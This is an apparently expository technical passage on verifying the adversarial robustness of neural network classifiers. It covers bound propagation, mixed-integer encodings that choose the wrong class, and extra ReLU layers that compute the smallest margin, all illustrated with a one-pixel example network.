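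The propagation works backwards from each row. A ReLU with a positive coefficient is replaced by a line below its graph and a ReLU with a negative coefficient by a line above it, so that the result is a lower bound on the margin. For b, the margin is 1.75 + h₁ − 2h₂. In the box, h₁ is at least 0 and h₂ is at most 0.5(1 − x), the upper edge of its triangle. The margin is therefore at least

1.75 + 0 − (1 − x) = 0.75 + x

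which is lowest at x = −1, where it equals −0.25. The same steps give 1 − 0.5x for a and 3.5 + 0.5x for c, with minima of 0.5 and 3. All three bounds happen to be exact here. In deeper networks they are usually too low.

Every row goes through the same operations, so a graphics processor can carry the whole matrix back through a layer with a few matrix multiplications. The ranges of the hidden units, which determine the triangles, don't depend on the wrong class, so the verifier can compute them once for all rows. The line below an unstable ReLU can have any slope from 0 to 1. The verifier can choose this slope separately for each row, so the bounds for each class can be as tight as in separate runs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN, which won that year, tightens such bounds by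 gradient ascent.

### Subtracting before bounding

Subtracting the logits before bounding them can give a tighter bound on the margin than bounding each logit separately and comparing the lowest value of y with the highest value of the wrong class. In the one-pixel network, h₁ and h₂ each range from 0 to 1. The logit of y is then at least 2 and that of a at most 2.5, so separate bounds show only that the margin over a is at least −0.5, which doesn't prove that y beats a. If we subtract first, the margin is 1.5 − h₁, which is at least 0.5, so y beats a.

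| Wrong class | Bounds on separate logits | Subtract, then bound | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| c | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Separate bounds allow h₁ to be 0 in the logit of y and 1 in the logit of a, although h₁ can't have both values for the same image. Bounding the difference between the logits instead cancels the shared part. If a hidden unit has weight w_y in the true logit and w_k in the wrong one, its contribution to the uncertainty is proportional to |w_y| + |w_k| with separate bounds and to |w_y − w_k| after subtraction. The second number is never larger, and it is smaller whenever the two weights have the same sign. For b, the two methods give the same result because y depends only on h₁ and b only on h₂.

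Troxell and colleagues use both methods in their proofs. For a convolutional network whose layers shrink any perturbation, they use the difference between the two rows of weights to bound how much the margin can fall. For networks with attention layers, they bound how far each logit can move. The true logit might fall and the wrong one rise by that full amount, so their proof requires the original margin to be more than twice the bound.

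### Worst-case margins in training

The vector of smallest margins can also be used in training. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2018) trained networks to be easy to certify. They computed a lower bound on each margin over the box and used these bounds in the loss function in place of the margins on the original image, so that training increased the bounds.

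The entries of this vector may come from different images. In the one-pixel network, the smallest margins for a, b and c are (0.5, −0.25, 3). The first occurs at x = 1 and the other two at x = −1, so no single image has all three. This doesn't affect verification, which checks the sign of each entry separately.

A training loss usually combines all the entries. The standard one, cross-entropy, can be written in terms of the margins as

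loss = log( 1 + Σ_k exp(−m_k) )

For the vector of smallest margins this gives 1.08. The highest loss on any image in the box is 0.94, at x = −1, where the margins are (1.5, −0.25, 3). The loss rises whenever a margin falls, so replacing each margin with its own minimum can only increase it. The result is therefore an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, even if every minimum is exact. Training to lower this bound still limits the true loss, but it also penalises margins that can't occur together.

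Wong and Kolter certified that their convolutional MNIST classifier had an error of at most about 5.8% for ε = 0.1. Tjeng and colleagues later found that the exact figure for the same classifier was 4.38%. The gap comes from the relaxation. Mixing different images does not contribute to it, because a certificate uses only the signs of the margins.

### Which class to check first

If a verifier runs the checks one after another, a good order can save time on networks that aren't robust. The runner-up on the original image isn't always the best class to check first, though it is the obvious choice. In the one-pixel network, the runner-up is a, and checking it first wastes a check.

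Guo and colleagues proposed an order that takes the size of the box into account. Their method first computes an interval for each logit over the whole box. It uses symbolic interval propagation, which expresses the bounds in terms of the input pixels and so avoids some of the imprecision of plain intervals. The method then computes the *label affinity* of each wrong class, which is the upper bound on that class's logit minus the lower bound on the true class's logit. It discards any class with a negative affinity, since that class can't be the predicted class anywhere in the box, and checks the rest from highest affinity to lowest.

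One example is an image of a 7 for which the network's highest probabilities are 72% for 7, 15% for 3 and 6% for 9. With ε = 3, measured in grey levels out of 255, the bounds rule out every wrong class, so no further check is needed to prove the network robust for this image. With ε = 5, the classes 3, 9 and 2 remain, in that order. With ε = 7, seven classes remain and 9 comes first.

Label affinity compares separate bounds on two logits, so it has the weakness described above. With the plain intervals for the one-pixel network, the affinity is 0.5 for a and 0.25 for b, and c is ruled out. The method would check a before b, as the runner-up rule does. Subtracting the logits before bounding would have proved a and c safe and left only b to check.

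To test the order, Guo and colleagues counted how often the class in each position had a counterexample. In most cases, the frequency fell steadily from the first position to the last. In one exception, the class in fourth position had counterexamples more often than the class in first. They attributed this to loose bounds.

They then added the method to four verifiers. MIPVerify, by Tjeng and colleagues, solves MILPs. Neurify combines symbolic intervals with repeated refinement. DeepZ and DeepPoly are faster but incomplete. They tested eight networks, with between 48 and 48,064 ReLUs, on the first 100 images of the MNIST test set. The abstract calls these networks "benchmark datasets".

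The paper defines gain as the time saved divided by the new total time, so a gain of 1 means verification was twice as fast. The largest gain was 218, for DeepZ on a network with 5,704 ReLUs and ε = 5. The total time for the 100 images fell from 2,362 seconds to less than 11, nearly all spent on sorting. The bounds had already ruled out every wrong class, so DeepZ had nothing left to check and the order didn't matter.

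Other gains were much smaller. For a network with 3,604 ReLUs, DeepZ's gain fell from 26 at ε = 1 to 4.7 at ε = 11 and 0.95 at ε = 15, and at ε = 25 the method made DeepZ slightly slower. DeepZ ran less than twice as fast as before in a little under half of its listed combinations of network and ε. The best gain was about 37 for MIPVerify and 4.55 for Neurify. Neurify is the most useful case for judging the order itself, because it already discarded impossible classes before the change.

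A simple calculation suggests why order alone can't achieve much more than this with ten classes. Suppose j of the K − 1 wrong classes have counterexamples, and the loop checks the classes in random order. On average it needs K/(j + 1) checks to reach the first counterexample, while a perfect order needs one. With ten classes, the random order needs five checks on average when j = 1, two when j = 4, and one when j = 9. If all checks take equally long, a perfect order is on average at most five times faster than a random one with ten classes, and at most 100 times faster with 200.

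If the network is robust, the order of the checks saves no time, because the loop has to prove every class safe. Guo and colleagues report little benefit for large boxes and for networks that are easy to fool, where many classes have counterexamples. They say sorting may then take more time than it saves. The order also matters less if a verifier begins with an attack. Troxell and colleagues note that attacks such as PGD often expose non-robust cases quickly. The images left for the per-class checks are then mostly robust, so the order rarely makes a difference.

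### How current tools state and process the "or"

Verifiers read the property from a file, usually in a language called VNN-LIB. It can express general robustness directly. For the one-pixel network, with the logits of y, a, b and c numbered from 0 to 3, the conditions are

```
(assert (and (>= X[0] -1.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (or (>= Y[1] Y[0])
            (>= Y[2] Y[0])
            (>= Y[3] Y[0])))
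```

The first line describes the box, and the rest describes a counterexample. All assertions in a file must hold at once, so the three comparisons have to be joined by "or" in a single assertion.

This notation follows version 2.0 of the language, which *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced in December 2025. Both versions have "and" and "or", but version 1.0 had no formal definition of its syntax or meaning. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) write in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that verifiers therefore implemented incompatible variants. The lack of a defined meaning also made it impossible to prove formally that a tool handled a file correctly. Version 2.0 specifies exactly which mathematical problem a file represents, so developers could now prove that splitting an "or" into separate queries preserves the answer.

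The yearly competition requires the "or" form. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the 2025 task files had to describe a violation of robustness as a list of alternatives, one for each wrong class. The main track that year included networks for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two collections of small colour photographs. They have 100 and 200 classes, so a general robustness property has 99 or 199 alternatives. The networks have between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters. Five of the seven competing tools entered both benchmarks.

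A bound-propagation verifier can turn the alternatives into the rows of a margin matrix. NNV and CORA, two of the five tools, instead compute a set that contains every output the network can produce on the box. To prove robustness, such a tool must show that the set doesn't meet any of the K − 1 half-spaces in which a wrong class scores higher than y. Most of the computation goes into finding the set, which doesn't depend on the wrong class. The zonotopes and star sets these tools use record how the logits vary together, so they avoid the loss of precision that comes from bounding each logit separately.

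Tools that accept only conditions joined by "and" need separate queries. Vehicle's *Verifying a specification* says that how to split a property by hand is not obvious, because one readable property may become many long, low-level queries. The Vehicle compiler splits the property automatically and uses the verifier's answers to determine whether the original property holds.

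## One mixed-integer program that chooses the wrong class itself

The K − 1 per-class checks share the same box, weights and unstable ReLUs, and differ only in the condition on the logits. A joint formulation can replace them with a single MILP. Besides the binary variables for the unstable ReLUs, it has a few more, called selection variables, that choose the wrong class. The solver searches over images, ReLU states and classes at the same time, so a single run decides general robustness.

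The best-known formulation of this kind is the one behind MIPVerify, which Tjeng and colleagues released in 2017 and published in 2019.

### Four inequalities for an unstable ReLU

Suppose a ReLU receives the input v and outputs h = max(0, v), and v lies between l and u within the box, with l negative and u positive. Tjeng and colleagues describe this unit with a binary variable g and four inequalities:

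- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ v
- h ≤ u·g
- h ≤ v − l·(1 − g)

If g = 0, the third inequality gives h ≤ 0, so h = 0, and the second then requires v ≤ 0. The fourth becomes h ≤ v − l, which always holds because v ≥ l. If g = 1, the fourth inequality gives h ≤ v, so h = v, and the first then requires v ≥ 0. The third becomes h ≤ u, which always holds. The two values of g therefore reproduce the two branches of the ReLU exactly.

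To find out which outputs are possible when the solver lets g take any value from 0 to 1, multiply the third inequality by −l and the fourth by u, both of which are positive, and add them. The terms with g cancel, which leaves

h ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l)

This is the line from (l, 0) to (u, u), the upper edge of the triangle in the triangle relaxation. For the neuron with l = −0.2 and u = 0.2, it is the earlier line 0.5(v + 0.2). Conversely, every point in the triangle satisfies all four inequalities if g = h/u. Relaxing the binary variable therefore gives exactly the triangle. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), which calls the MILP the root of many verification algorithms, derives the triangle in the same way and calls it the "Planet relaxation", after a verifier from 2017.

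The encoding is this tight only because it uses separate bounds l and u. Some early MILP verifiers, including the one in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017), replaced both −l and u with a single constant M at least as large as either. The encoding is still exact when g is 0 or 1, but the relaxation allows outputs up to (v + M)/2. With l = −0.2, u = 1 and M = 1, it allows an output of 0.4 for an input of −0.2, where the ReLU outputs 0 and the triangle allows only 0.

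Tjeng and colleagues measured the slowdown by making this change in their own verifier. On the MNIST network that had taken 3.5 seconds per image, the average rose to 4,598 seconds, nearly all of it spent computing bounds before the main search. *SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) nevertheless presents the single-constant form and credits Tjeng and colleagues with it.

### Choosing the highest wrong logit

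Let m (distinct from the margins m_k) be the highest logit among the wrong classes on a given image. The image is a counterexample if m is at least the logit of y, so a tie counts as a failure. The constraints have to force m to equal the highest wrong-class logit exactly.

Suppose we have bounds l_k ≤ z_k ≤ u_k on each wrong logit within the box. The formulation gives each wrong class k a selection variable s_k and requires that

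- m ≥ z_k for every wrong class k
- m ≤ z_k + C_k·(1 − s_k) for every wrong class k
- each s_k is 0 or 1, and together they add up to 1

For the selected class, the second constraint is m ≤ z_k. For any other class, it should have no effect, so the constant C_k must be at least as large as m − z_k can get. If the solver has selected some other class j, then m = z_j, which is at most u_j, while z_k is at least l_k. The constant can therefore be

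C_k = (highest u_j among the wrong classes j other than k) − l_k

To prove the encoding correct, first take any solution of the constraints. Exactly one selection variable is 1, say the one for class t. Then m is both at most and at least z_t, so m equals z_t. Since m is also at least every other wrong logit, it is the highest wrong logit.

For any image in the box, we can set m to the highest wrong logit and select a class t that has this logit. Both constraints for t then hold. For every other class k, m is at most u_t and z_k is at least l_k, so m − z_k is at most C_k. The constraints therefore exclude no image. If two wrong classes tie for the highest logit, the solver may select either.

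The whole construction adds K − 1 binary variables, or nine for MNIST, where the ReLUs alone can need more than a hundred.

### The one-pixel network as a single program

In the one-pixel network, h₁ and h₂ range from 0 to 1. The logit of a = 0.5 + 2h₁ therefore lies between 0.5 and 2.5, that of b = 0.25 + 2h₂ between 0.25 and 2.25, and that of c = −2 + h₁ + h₂ between −2 and 0. Since c can't exceed 0 and a is always at least 0.5, c is never the highest wrong class and needs no selection variable. The constants for the other two are 2.25 − 0.5 = 1.75 for a and 2.5 − 0.25 = 2.25 for b. The complete program is

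```
minimise    2 + h₁ − m

subject to  −1 ≤ x ≤ 1
            h₁ ≥ 0,  h₁ ≥ x,   h₁ ≤ g₁,  h₁ ≤ x + (1 − g₁)
            h₂ ≥ 0,  h₂ ≥ −x,  h₂ ≤ g₂,  h₂ ≤ −x + (1 − g₂)
            m ≥ a,   m ≤ a + 1.75(1 − s_a)
            m ≥ b,   m ≤ b + 2.25(1 − s_b)
            s_a + s_b = 1
            g₁, g₂, s_a and s_b are 0 or 1
```

The objective is the logit of y minus the highest wrong logit, m. If s_b = 1, then m = b and the objective is 1.75 + h₁ − 2h₂. Its minimum is −0.25, at x = −1, where m = 2.25. If s_a = 1, then m = a and the objective is 1.5 − h₁, which is at least 0.5. A single run therefore finds the smallest margin (−0.25), the image where it occurs (x = −1) and the class responsible (b, since s_b = 1).

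At this optimum, the constraint m ≤ a + 1.75 holds with equality, since a = 0.5. If the constant were 1 instead of 1.75, selecting b would require b ≤ a + 1, which excludes every image with h₂ above 0.625. All the counterexamples have h₂ of at least 0.875, so the solver would miss them and wrongly report that the network is robust, with a smallest margin of 0.5. A constant that is too large doesn't cause wrong answers, but it weakens the relaxation.

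Bosman and colleagues had to supply such constants for a solver that has no built-in way to state "if this binary variable is 1, then this constraint applies". Their conversion program takes each constant from an upper bound in the problem file, or uses 100 if there is none. That default is safe only if the variable with the missing bound never exceeds 100.

### A simpler variant, and what each can optimise

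To decide robustness, a solver doesn't need the highest wrong logit. It is enough that the selected class reaches y:

- z_k ≥ z_y − D_k·(1 − s_k) for every wrong class k
- each s_k is 0 or 1, and together they add up to 1

For the selected class, the first line reduces to z_k ≥ z_y. For the other classes, the first line must hold everywhere in the box, so D_k must be at least the largest margin over k there. In the one-pixel network, D_k is 1.5 for a, 2.75 for b and 4 for c. The constraints have a solution for every x from −1 to −0.875, always with s_b = 1. If several wrong classes score higher than y on an image, the solver may select any of them, so the selected class may not be the network's prediction.

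This variant has no variable for the smallest margin, so the solver can't minimise it directly. The solver can look for any counterexample, or for the one closest to the original image. The formulation with m can also do both if we add the constraint m ≥ z_y, and it can minimise the margin as well. When the solver only needs to make m large, the constraints m ≥ z_k are unnecessary, because it will pick the highest wrong logit anyway.

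The two variants also correspond to the two versions of targeted robustness. If we fix s_t = 1 for one wrong class t, the simpler variant tests only whether t's logit reaches y's, which is the pairwise version. The formulation with m, including all the constraints m ≥ z_k and m ≥ z_y, tests whether t has the highest logit, which is the top-class version. We can also allow a few wrong classes by fixing the other selection variables at 0. Tjeng and colleagues describe such searches for a set of target labels, using the top-class condition.

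Cheng and colleagues used the simpler variant before Tjeng and colleagues released theirs, but they required the selection variables to add up to at least k, and k was 2 in their experiments. A counterexample then needs two wrong classes that both reach the true one. In the one-pixel network, b reaches y at a distance of 0.875 from the original image, but two wrong classes both reach y only at x = −4. With k = 2, the reported distance would be 4 instead of 0.875, and the box with ε = 1 would pass. Their guarantee is therefore weaker than general robustness unless k = 1.

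Cheng and colleagues made this choice because their program varies both the original image and the perturbation to find the smallest change that works on at least one image the network assigns to a given class. Some of those images lie on the boundary between two classes, so with k = 1 the smallest change could be zero. Cheng and colleagues also exclude images on which the network isn't confident enough.

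### What a single search can share

The best argument for a joint formulation is that a result for one class can reduce the work on the others. Once the solver has found the margin of −0.25 for b, it can discard any subproblem with a lower bound above −0.25, whichever classes that subproblem still allows. In a subproblem where the class has not yet been fixed, a single bound also covers all the remaining classes.

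The benefit is easiest to see when searching for the smallest distortion. Without limits on pixel values, the distances for a, b and c in the one-pixel network are 1.5, 0.875 and 4. Once a joint search has found the counterexample at 0.875, it only has to prove that a and c need a larger change, not find their exact distances. A loop of separate checks can get the same benefit by passing the best distance from one check to the next, but independent parallel checks can't.

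The solver can stop even earlier if we only need to know whether the classifier is robust. In *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, Kim and Luedtke (2025) end the search as soon as they find a counterexample or a bound that rules one out. In a joint formulation, that single bound covers every wrong class.

### Dropping classes before the search

Class elimination removes selection variables using bounds the verifier has already computed. The two ways to do this preserve different things.

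If u_k is below l_j for two wrong classes k and j, then k never has the highest wrong logit, and the verifier can leave it out of the maximum. This rule removed c from the one-pixel program. It works even if k beats y on some image, because j beats y by more there and the solver still finds the counterexample, with j as the wrong class. Leaving k out doesn't change m on any image, so the smallest margin stays the same.

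For the same reason, this rule is wrong for a pairwise targeted check. Even if t always scores below another wrong class u, it may still score above y, and leaving t out would hide that violation.

A verifier can also compare a wrong class k with *y* and drop k if the lower bound on *y*'s margin over it is positive, because k then can't produce a counterexample. In the one-pixel network, this rules out a and c, so the joint problem becomes a single targeted check for b. Dropping these classes doesn't change the verdict, but it can change the smallest margin the program returns. If the smallest margin over b were 1 instead of −0.25, the remaining program would return 1, although the margin over a can fall to 0.5.

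Tjeng and colleagues state the first rule with "≤" instead of "<". Taken literally, this would make a class eliminate itself in the rare case where its logit is constant throughout the box and higher than every other class's lower bound. Their pseudocode uses "<", which avoids the problem.

The same pseudocode saves time on the bounds by starting with interval arithmetic and using linear programs only for the classes that the intervals haven't ruled out. For a ReLU, it stops as soon as a bound shows that the unit is stable. Without this step-by-step tightening, the average time per image on the MNIST network rose from 3.5 to 7.8 seconds.

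### The evidence from MIPVerify

Tjeng and colleagues computed an exact adversarial error of 4.38%, the first for any MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1. This includes the 1.89% of test images that the network misclassifies without perturbation. Verifying the full test set took about ten hours on eight processor cores.

A joint formulation was practical for this network, but the result is weak evidence of how well the solver handles the choice of class. Of the 3.52 seconds per image, the solver spent 3.44 computing bounds and only 0.08 searching. For more than 95% of the images, it didn't have to branch on any binary variables.

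The method also worked on a much larger network, with 107,496 ReLUs, for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. At ε = 8/255, it timed out on only 0.31% of the images. It did far worse on an MNIST network with 500 ReLUs, where it could only bound the error between 14.36% and 30.81%. An incomplete verifier designed for that network had proved robustness for 372 of the images on which the method timed out.

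The choice of solver also mattered. These results come from Gurobi, a commercial solver. The free solver GLPK ran out of time on almost 4% of the images, so it only narrowed the first network's error to between 3.50% and 7.30%.

Tjeng and colleagues compared five MNIST networks at ε = 0.1 to explain the differences in running time. The table gives averages per image. An eliminated label is a class whose highest possible logit is below the lowest possible logit of some other class.

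| Network | Time (s) | Labels eliminated | Possibly unstable ReLUs | All ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, trained with certified bounds | 46.33 | 6.87 | 312 | 48,064 |
| Small convolutional, trained with certified bounds | 3.52 | 6.57 | 121 | 4,804 |
| Small convolutional, trained on attacks | 135.74 | 3.14 | 546 | 4,804 |
| Two hidden layers, trained on attacks | 3.69 | 4.77 | 55 | 400 |
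| One hidden layer, trained with a semidefinite bound | 312.43 | 0.00 | 298 | 500 |

They conclude that verification takes longer when the verifier can eliminate fewer labels and when more ReLUs are unstable. The second and third networks, which have the same architecture, are consistent with this, but comparing them can't show how much of the extra time is due to the choice of class. The slower network has fewer than half as many eliminated labels, but it also has 4.5 times as many unstable ReLUs, and its weights come from a different training method. Loose bounds both reduce the number of labels the verifier can eliminate and increase the number of unstable ReLUs.

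In another set of their results, however, the time fell even though fewer labels were eliminated. They trained the small convolutional architecture with certified bounds for ε = 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and tested each network at its own ε. As ε increased, the average number of eliminated labels fell from 5.84 to 4.57 to 2.67, and the time fell from 7.32 seconds to 5.13 to 5.07. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the class choice either. The three networks have different weights, and the share of images with a counterexample rose from about 11% to 49%, which may have made many cases quicker to settle.

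A fair test would run the same network on the same images and boxes, with and without class elimination. Tjeng and colleagues switched off three other features of their verifier in this way, but not class elimination.

MIPVerify's best-known speed result is that it found the smallest *targeted* distortion two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex. Because the wrong class was fixed in advance, this comparison is evidence for the ReLU encoding and the bounds, but it doesn't test the joint formulation with its selection variables. The error rates, by contrast, are for general robustness.

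### How other MILP verifiers state misclassification

Some MILPs in the literature leave out some of the wrong classes, even in papers about robustness in general. Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, looked for the smallest change that makes the network classify a digit as the one five places further on, so that a 0 becomes a 5 and a 6 becomes a 1. They required the output for the new digit to be at least 20% higher than every other output. These conditions must all hold, so they need no selection variables.

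The survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) notes that such conditions restrict the search and can't prove that no adversarial example exists. The network may never misclassify an altered 0 as a 5 but easily misclassify it as a 6. Fischetti and Jo's paper encodes max pooling, a layer that outputs the largest of several numbers, with binary variables that add up to 1 and pick the largest input. The same technique would have allowed a joint formulation, but they didn't apply it to the classes.

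*FormuEvo* (2026) uses language models to search for MILP formulations that solvers handle well, and neural network verification is one of its problems. Its standard formulation of that problem is also targeted. The stated goal is to make the network predict a specified wrong label, but the constraint is only the pairwise condition that this label's logit be at least as large as the true class's.

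*Attack-Guided Efficient Robustness Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, by Zhu, Wang and colleagues, has a more serious mismatch. It defines robustness as general robustness, and its tool, Agrify, returns "robust" if its MILP has no solution. By default, however, the MILP tests only the class with the second-highest score on the original image. In the one-pixel network this class is a, which never reaches y, so Agrify would return "robust" and miss the counterexamples for b.

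On three of the four MNIST networks tested, Agrify found as many robust images as the verifier Venus. The runner-up may have been the right class to check on those images, or the experiments may not have used the default setting. Either way, a result of "no solution" proves general robustness only if the program can choose any wrong class that could score higher than y.

Bosman and colleagues use a joint formulation that maximises the highest wrong logit minus the logit of y, so a network is robust if the optimum is negative. Because each image needs only one optimisation problem, they can save the solver's search tree and reuse it for a different ε, a different image or a modified network.

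*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) extends the selection from wrong classes to images. Its verifier, BaVerLy, encodes the highest wrong logit as Tjeng and colleagues do, but one program covers the boxes around several images of the same class. BaVerLy computes bounds for each box separately up to some layer of the network. From there on, a second set of binary variables, one per image and adding up to 1, selects the box to which the values belong.

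If the program has no solution, every image in the batch is robust. If it has one, BaVerLy checks the selected image alone, because the program only approximates the early layers and the counterexample may not be real. The solver then continues with the remaining images. This was 2.3 times faster on average than verifying one image at a time, and 4.1 times faster at best. Both methods encode the classes the same way, so the comparison measures the gain from grouping images.

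Kim and Luedtke choose the class in the objective instead of through m. They study binarized networks, in which every hidden unit outputs one of two values, encoded as 0 or 1. Their objective is in effect the sum of the wrong classes' leads over y, each multiplied by its selection variable, so that only the selected lead counts. The sum contains products of a selection variable s and a hidden output h. Since both are 0 or 1, a new variable p can replace each product, with the constraints p ≤ s, p ≤ h and p ≥ s + h − 1. This requires no large constants but adds a variable for every pair of a wrong class and a unit in the last hidden layer, which makes 900 new variables for nine wrong classes and 100 units.

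Xu and colleagues instead minimise the margin over one competing class. They note that one can equally add a linear layer that outputs all the margins and take the smallest. The layer is easy to encode, but taking the smallest margin again introduces an "or" between the outputs, so the solver needs either one run per output or a way to select one.

Their method also shows that fixing the class can save binary variables. When the solver minimises the margin, an unstable ReLU in the last hidden layer needs no binary variable if its weight in the margin is positive, because the solver already makes its output as small as h ≥ 0 and h ≥ v allow. The margin for b is 1.75 + h₁ − 2h₂, so only h₂ needs a binary variable, and the margin for a is 1.5 − h₁, so only h₁ needs one. The joint program covers both classes, so it needs binary variables for both ReLUs as well as those that select the class.

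## Extra layers that output the smallest margin

A joint formulation requires access to the solver's constraints, but many verifiers accept only a network and one linear condition on its output. For these verifiers, one can add a few layers after the logits to compute the smallest margin. The verifier then checks whether this single output can be negative. If it is positive throughout the box, the original network is generally robust.

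The condition on the output is then one linear inequality, however many classes there are, so a single verifier run is enough. The ReLUs in the new layers encode the "or" over the wrong classes, and complete verifiers already split ReLUs into cases. An attack such as PGD can use the same output, because it only has to push one number below 0. The extended network is an ordinary network, so the construction can be tested by running it on a few images and comparing its output with the original network's smallest margin. The main drawback is that the new layers can loosen the verifier's bounds.

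### Any property as one number

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) gives a general method for rewriting verification problems in a canonical form. The rewritten network has one output, and the property holds if the minimum of that output over the input region is positive.

For a single inequality c·z ≥ b, it is enough to add a linear layer with weights c and bias −b. In their toy example, two inputs range from −2 to 2, and the network computes

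−max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, −x₁ − x₂)

The property is that this value always exceeds −5, so the extra layer adds 5. The original output never falls below −4, so the new minimum is 1 and the property holds.

When there are several inequalities, the layer computes c_i·z − b_i for each one. The next layer takes the smallest of these numbers if the inequalities are joined by "and", and the largest if they are joined by "or". Repeatedly taking minimums and maximums in this way reduces any combination of "and" and "or" to one number. General robustness requires y to score higher than every wrong class, so the layer takes the minimum. The top-class version of targeted robustness requires at least one class to score higher than t, so the layer takes the maximum.

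Mixed conditions work too. Suppose a user of the one-pixel network accepts the predictions y and b, but not a or c. For each of a and c, at least one of y and b then has to score higher, which gives the output

min( max(y − a, b − a), max(y − c, b − c) )

At x = −1, 0 and 1, this equals 1.75, 1.5 and 0.5. It never falls below 0.5, because y alone always exceeds a by at least 0.5 and c by at least 3. The network therefore satisfies this property, although it isn't generally robust.

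Bunel and colleagues say the canonical form lets a single procedure handle properties with several "or" clauses, which Katz and colleagues had split into separate queries. Bunel and colleagues don't say that the form makes verification easier, and *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) repeats that it doesn't.

Minimising the output also helped in practice. Bunel and colleagues tested several MILP encodings on 500 properties of a network that predicts vehicle collisions. Only the encoding that minimised the output solved all 500 correctly. The others searched for any solution with an output of at most 0, and sometimes stopped at a false counterexample with an output of exactly 0, which the large constants in the encoding had allowed.

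Their best method was also about a hundred times faster than Reluplex on a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which they attribute to tighter bounds and better choices of where to split. They put the problems into the canonical form for every method, so the speedup isn't evidence that the form helps.

### Building the minimum from ReLUs

The first extra layer computes the K − 1 margins. It is linear, so it can merge with the network's last layer, as in the margin matrix. The rest of the construction repeats one formula:

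min(p, q) = p − max(0, p − q)

If p is larger than q, the ReLU outputs p − q, and subtracting this from p leaves q. Otherwise the ReLU outputs 0 and p remains. Each step replaces two numbers with one, so K − 1 margins take K − 2 steps and K − 2 ReLUs.

A balanced tree compares the margins in pairs, then compares the smaller margin from each pair in the same way until one remains. This adds log₂(K − 1) layers of ReLUs, rounded up, whereas comparing the margins one after another would add K − 2 layers. With ten classes, the number of values falls from 9 to 5, 3, 2 and 1, so the tree adds four layers.

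The formula needs p twice, once inside the ReLU and once outside. A skip connection can carry p past the ReLU unchanged, but some verifiers don't accept skip connections. Neurify, for example, requires convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, all with ReLUs, according to *DNNV*. In such a network p has to pass through a ReLU itself, which would turn a negative value into 0. There are two ways around this:

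- Split p into max(0, p) − max(0, −p). Each minimum then takes three ReLUs. Safran (2026), in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks*, uses the same three units for the maximum of two numbers.
- Find a lower bound l on p within the box and write p as max(0, p − l) + l. Bunel and colleagues use this version, which takes two ReLUs per minimum. The additional ReLU is stably active, so the verifier never has to split it.

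The second method works only if the bound l is valid. If l were mistakenly set to 0.5 for the margin over b in the one-pixel network, the method would turn a margin of −0.25 into 0.5 and hide the counterexample.

When a round has an odd number of values, one of them has no partner. Without skip connections, carrying it to the next round takes two more ReLUs with the first method and one with the second. The totals are:

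| | K = 10 | K = 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Margins | 9 | 999 |
| Pairwise minima | 8 | 998 |
| Added ReLU layers | 4 | 10 |
| ReLUs with skip connections | 8 | 998 |
| ReLUs without them, using lower bounds | 19 | 1,999 |
| ReLUs without them, splitting by sign | 30 | 3,000 |

For ten classes, even the largest of these counts is small compared with the 4,804 ReLUs in Tjeng and colleagues' MNIST network. With skip connections or valid lower bounds, at most K − 2 of the new ReLUs can be unstable, so a MILP needs at most K − 2 binary variables to encode them. This is one fewer than the K − 1 selection variables in a joint formulation without class elimination.

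### The one-pixel network with two more ReLUs

The one-pixel network has three wrong classes, so two minima are enough. With m_a, m_b and m_c for the three margins, the new layers compute

- r₁ = max(0, m_a − m_b) and p = m_a − r₁
- r₂ = max(0, p − m_c) and output = p − r₂

| | x = −1 | x = 0 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margins (m_a, m_b, m_c) | (1.5, −0.25, 3) | (1.5, 1.75, 4) | (0.5, 2.75, 4) |
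| r₁ | 1.75 | 0 | 0 |
| p | −0.25 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| r₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output | **−0.25** | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The output is negative at x = −1, so this image is a counterexample. Running the original network on the image identifies the wrong class, which the single output number can't show.

Only the first of the two new ReLUs is unstable. Its input, −0.25 − 2h₁ + 2h₂, ranges from −2.25 to 1.75 and changes sign at x = −0.125, where b overtakes a as the strongest wrong class. The second ReLU always outputs 0, because p is at most 1.5 and the margin over c is at least 3. A verifier that computes these bounds can remove this ReLU and thereby eliminate class c.

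### Fewer layers, or a built-in minimum

Some constructions are shallower than a balanced tree. Researchers had conjectured that computing the maximum of n numbers requires log₂ n hidden layers, rounded up, until *Better Neural Network Expressivity* (2025) described a shallower network. Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) proved in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* that two hidden layers are enough for any n. The same holds for the minimum, which can be computed by negating the inputs, taking their maximum and negating the result.

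The shallow networks would be worse for verification because they need many more ReLUs. Safran proved that, with two hidden layers, at least one layer must contain roughly n²/8 ReLUs for n margins. For 999 margins that is about 124,500, compared with 998 in the whole tree. The explicit construction by Brunck and colleagues is far larger. For nine margins, its main sum has more than 46 million terms, each a small two-layer network.

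Some verifiers accept a maximum or minimum layer directly, so the user doesn't have to build it from ReLUs. Planet, an early complete verifier, can split on which input to the layer is largest. For MILP solvers, Bunel and colleagues encode a maximum layer the same way Tjeng and colleagues encode the highest wrong logit, but with slightly larger constants. Adding the layer to the network can therefore give the solver nearly the same program as a joint formulation.

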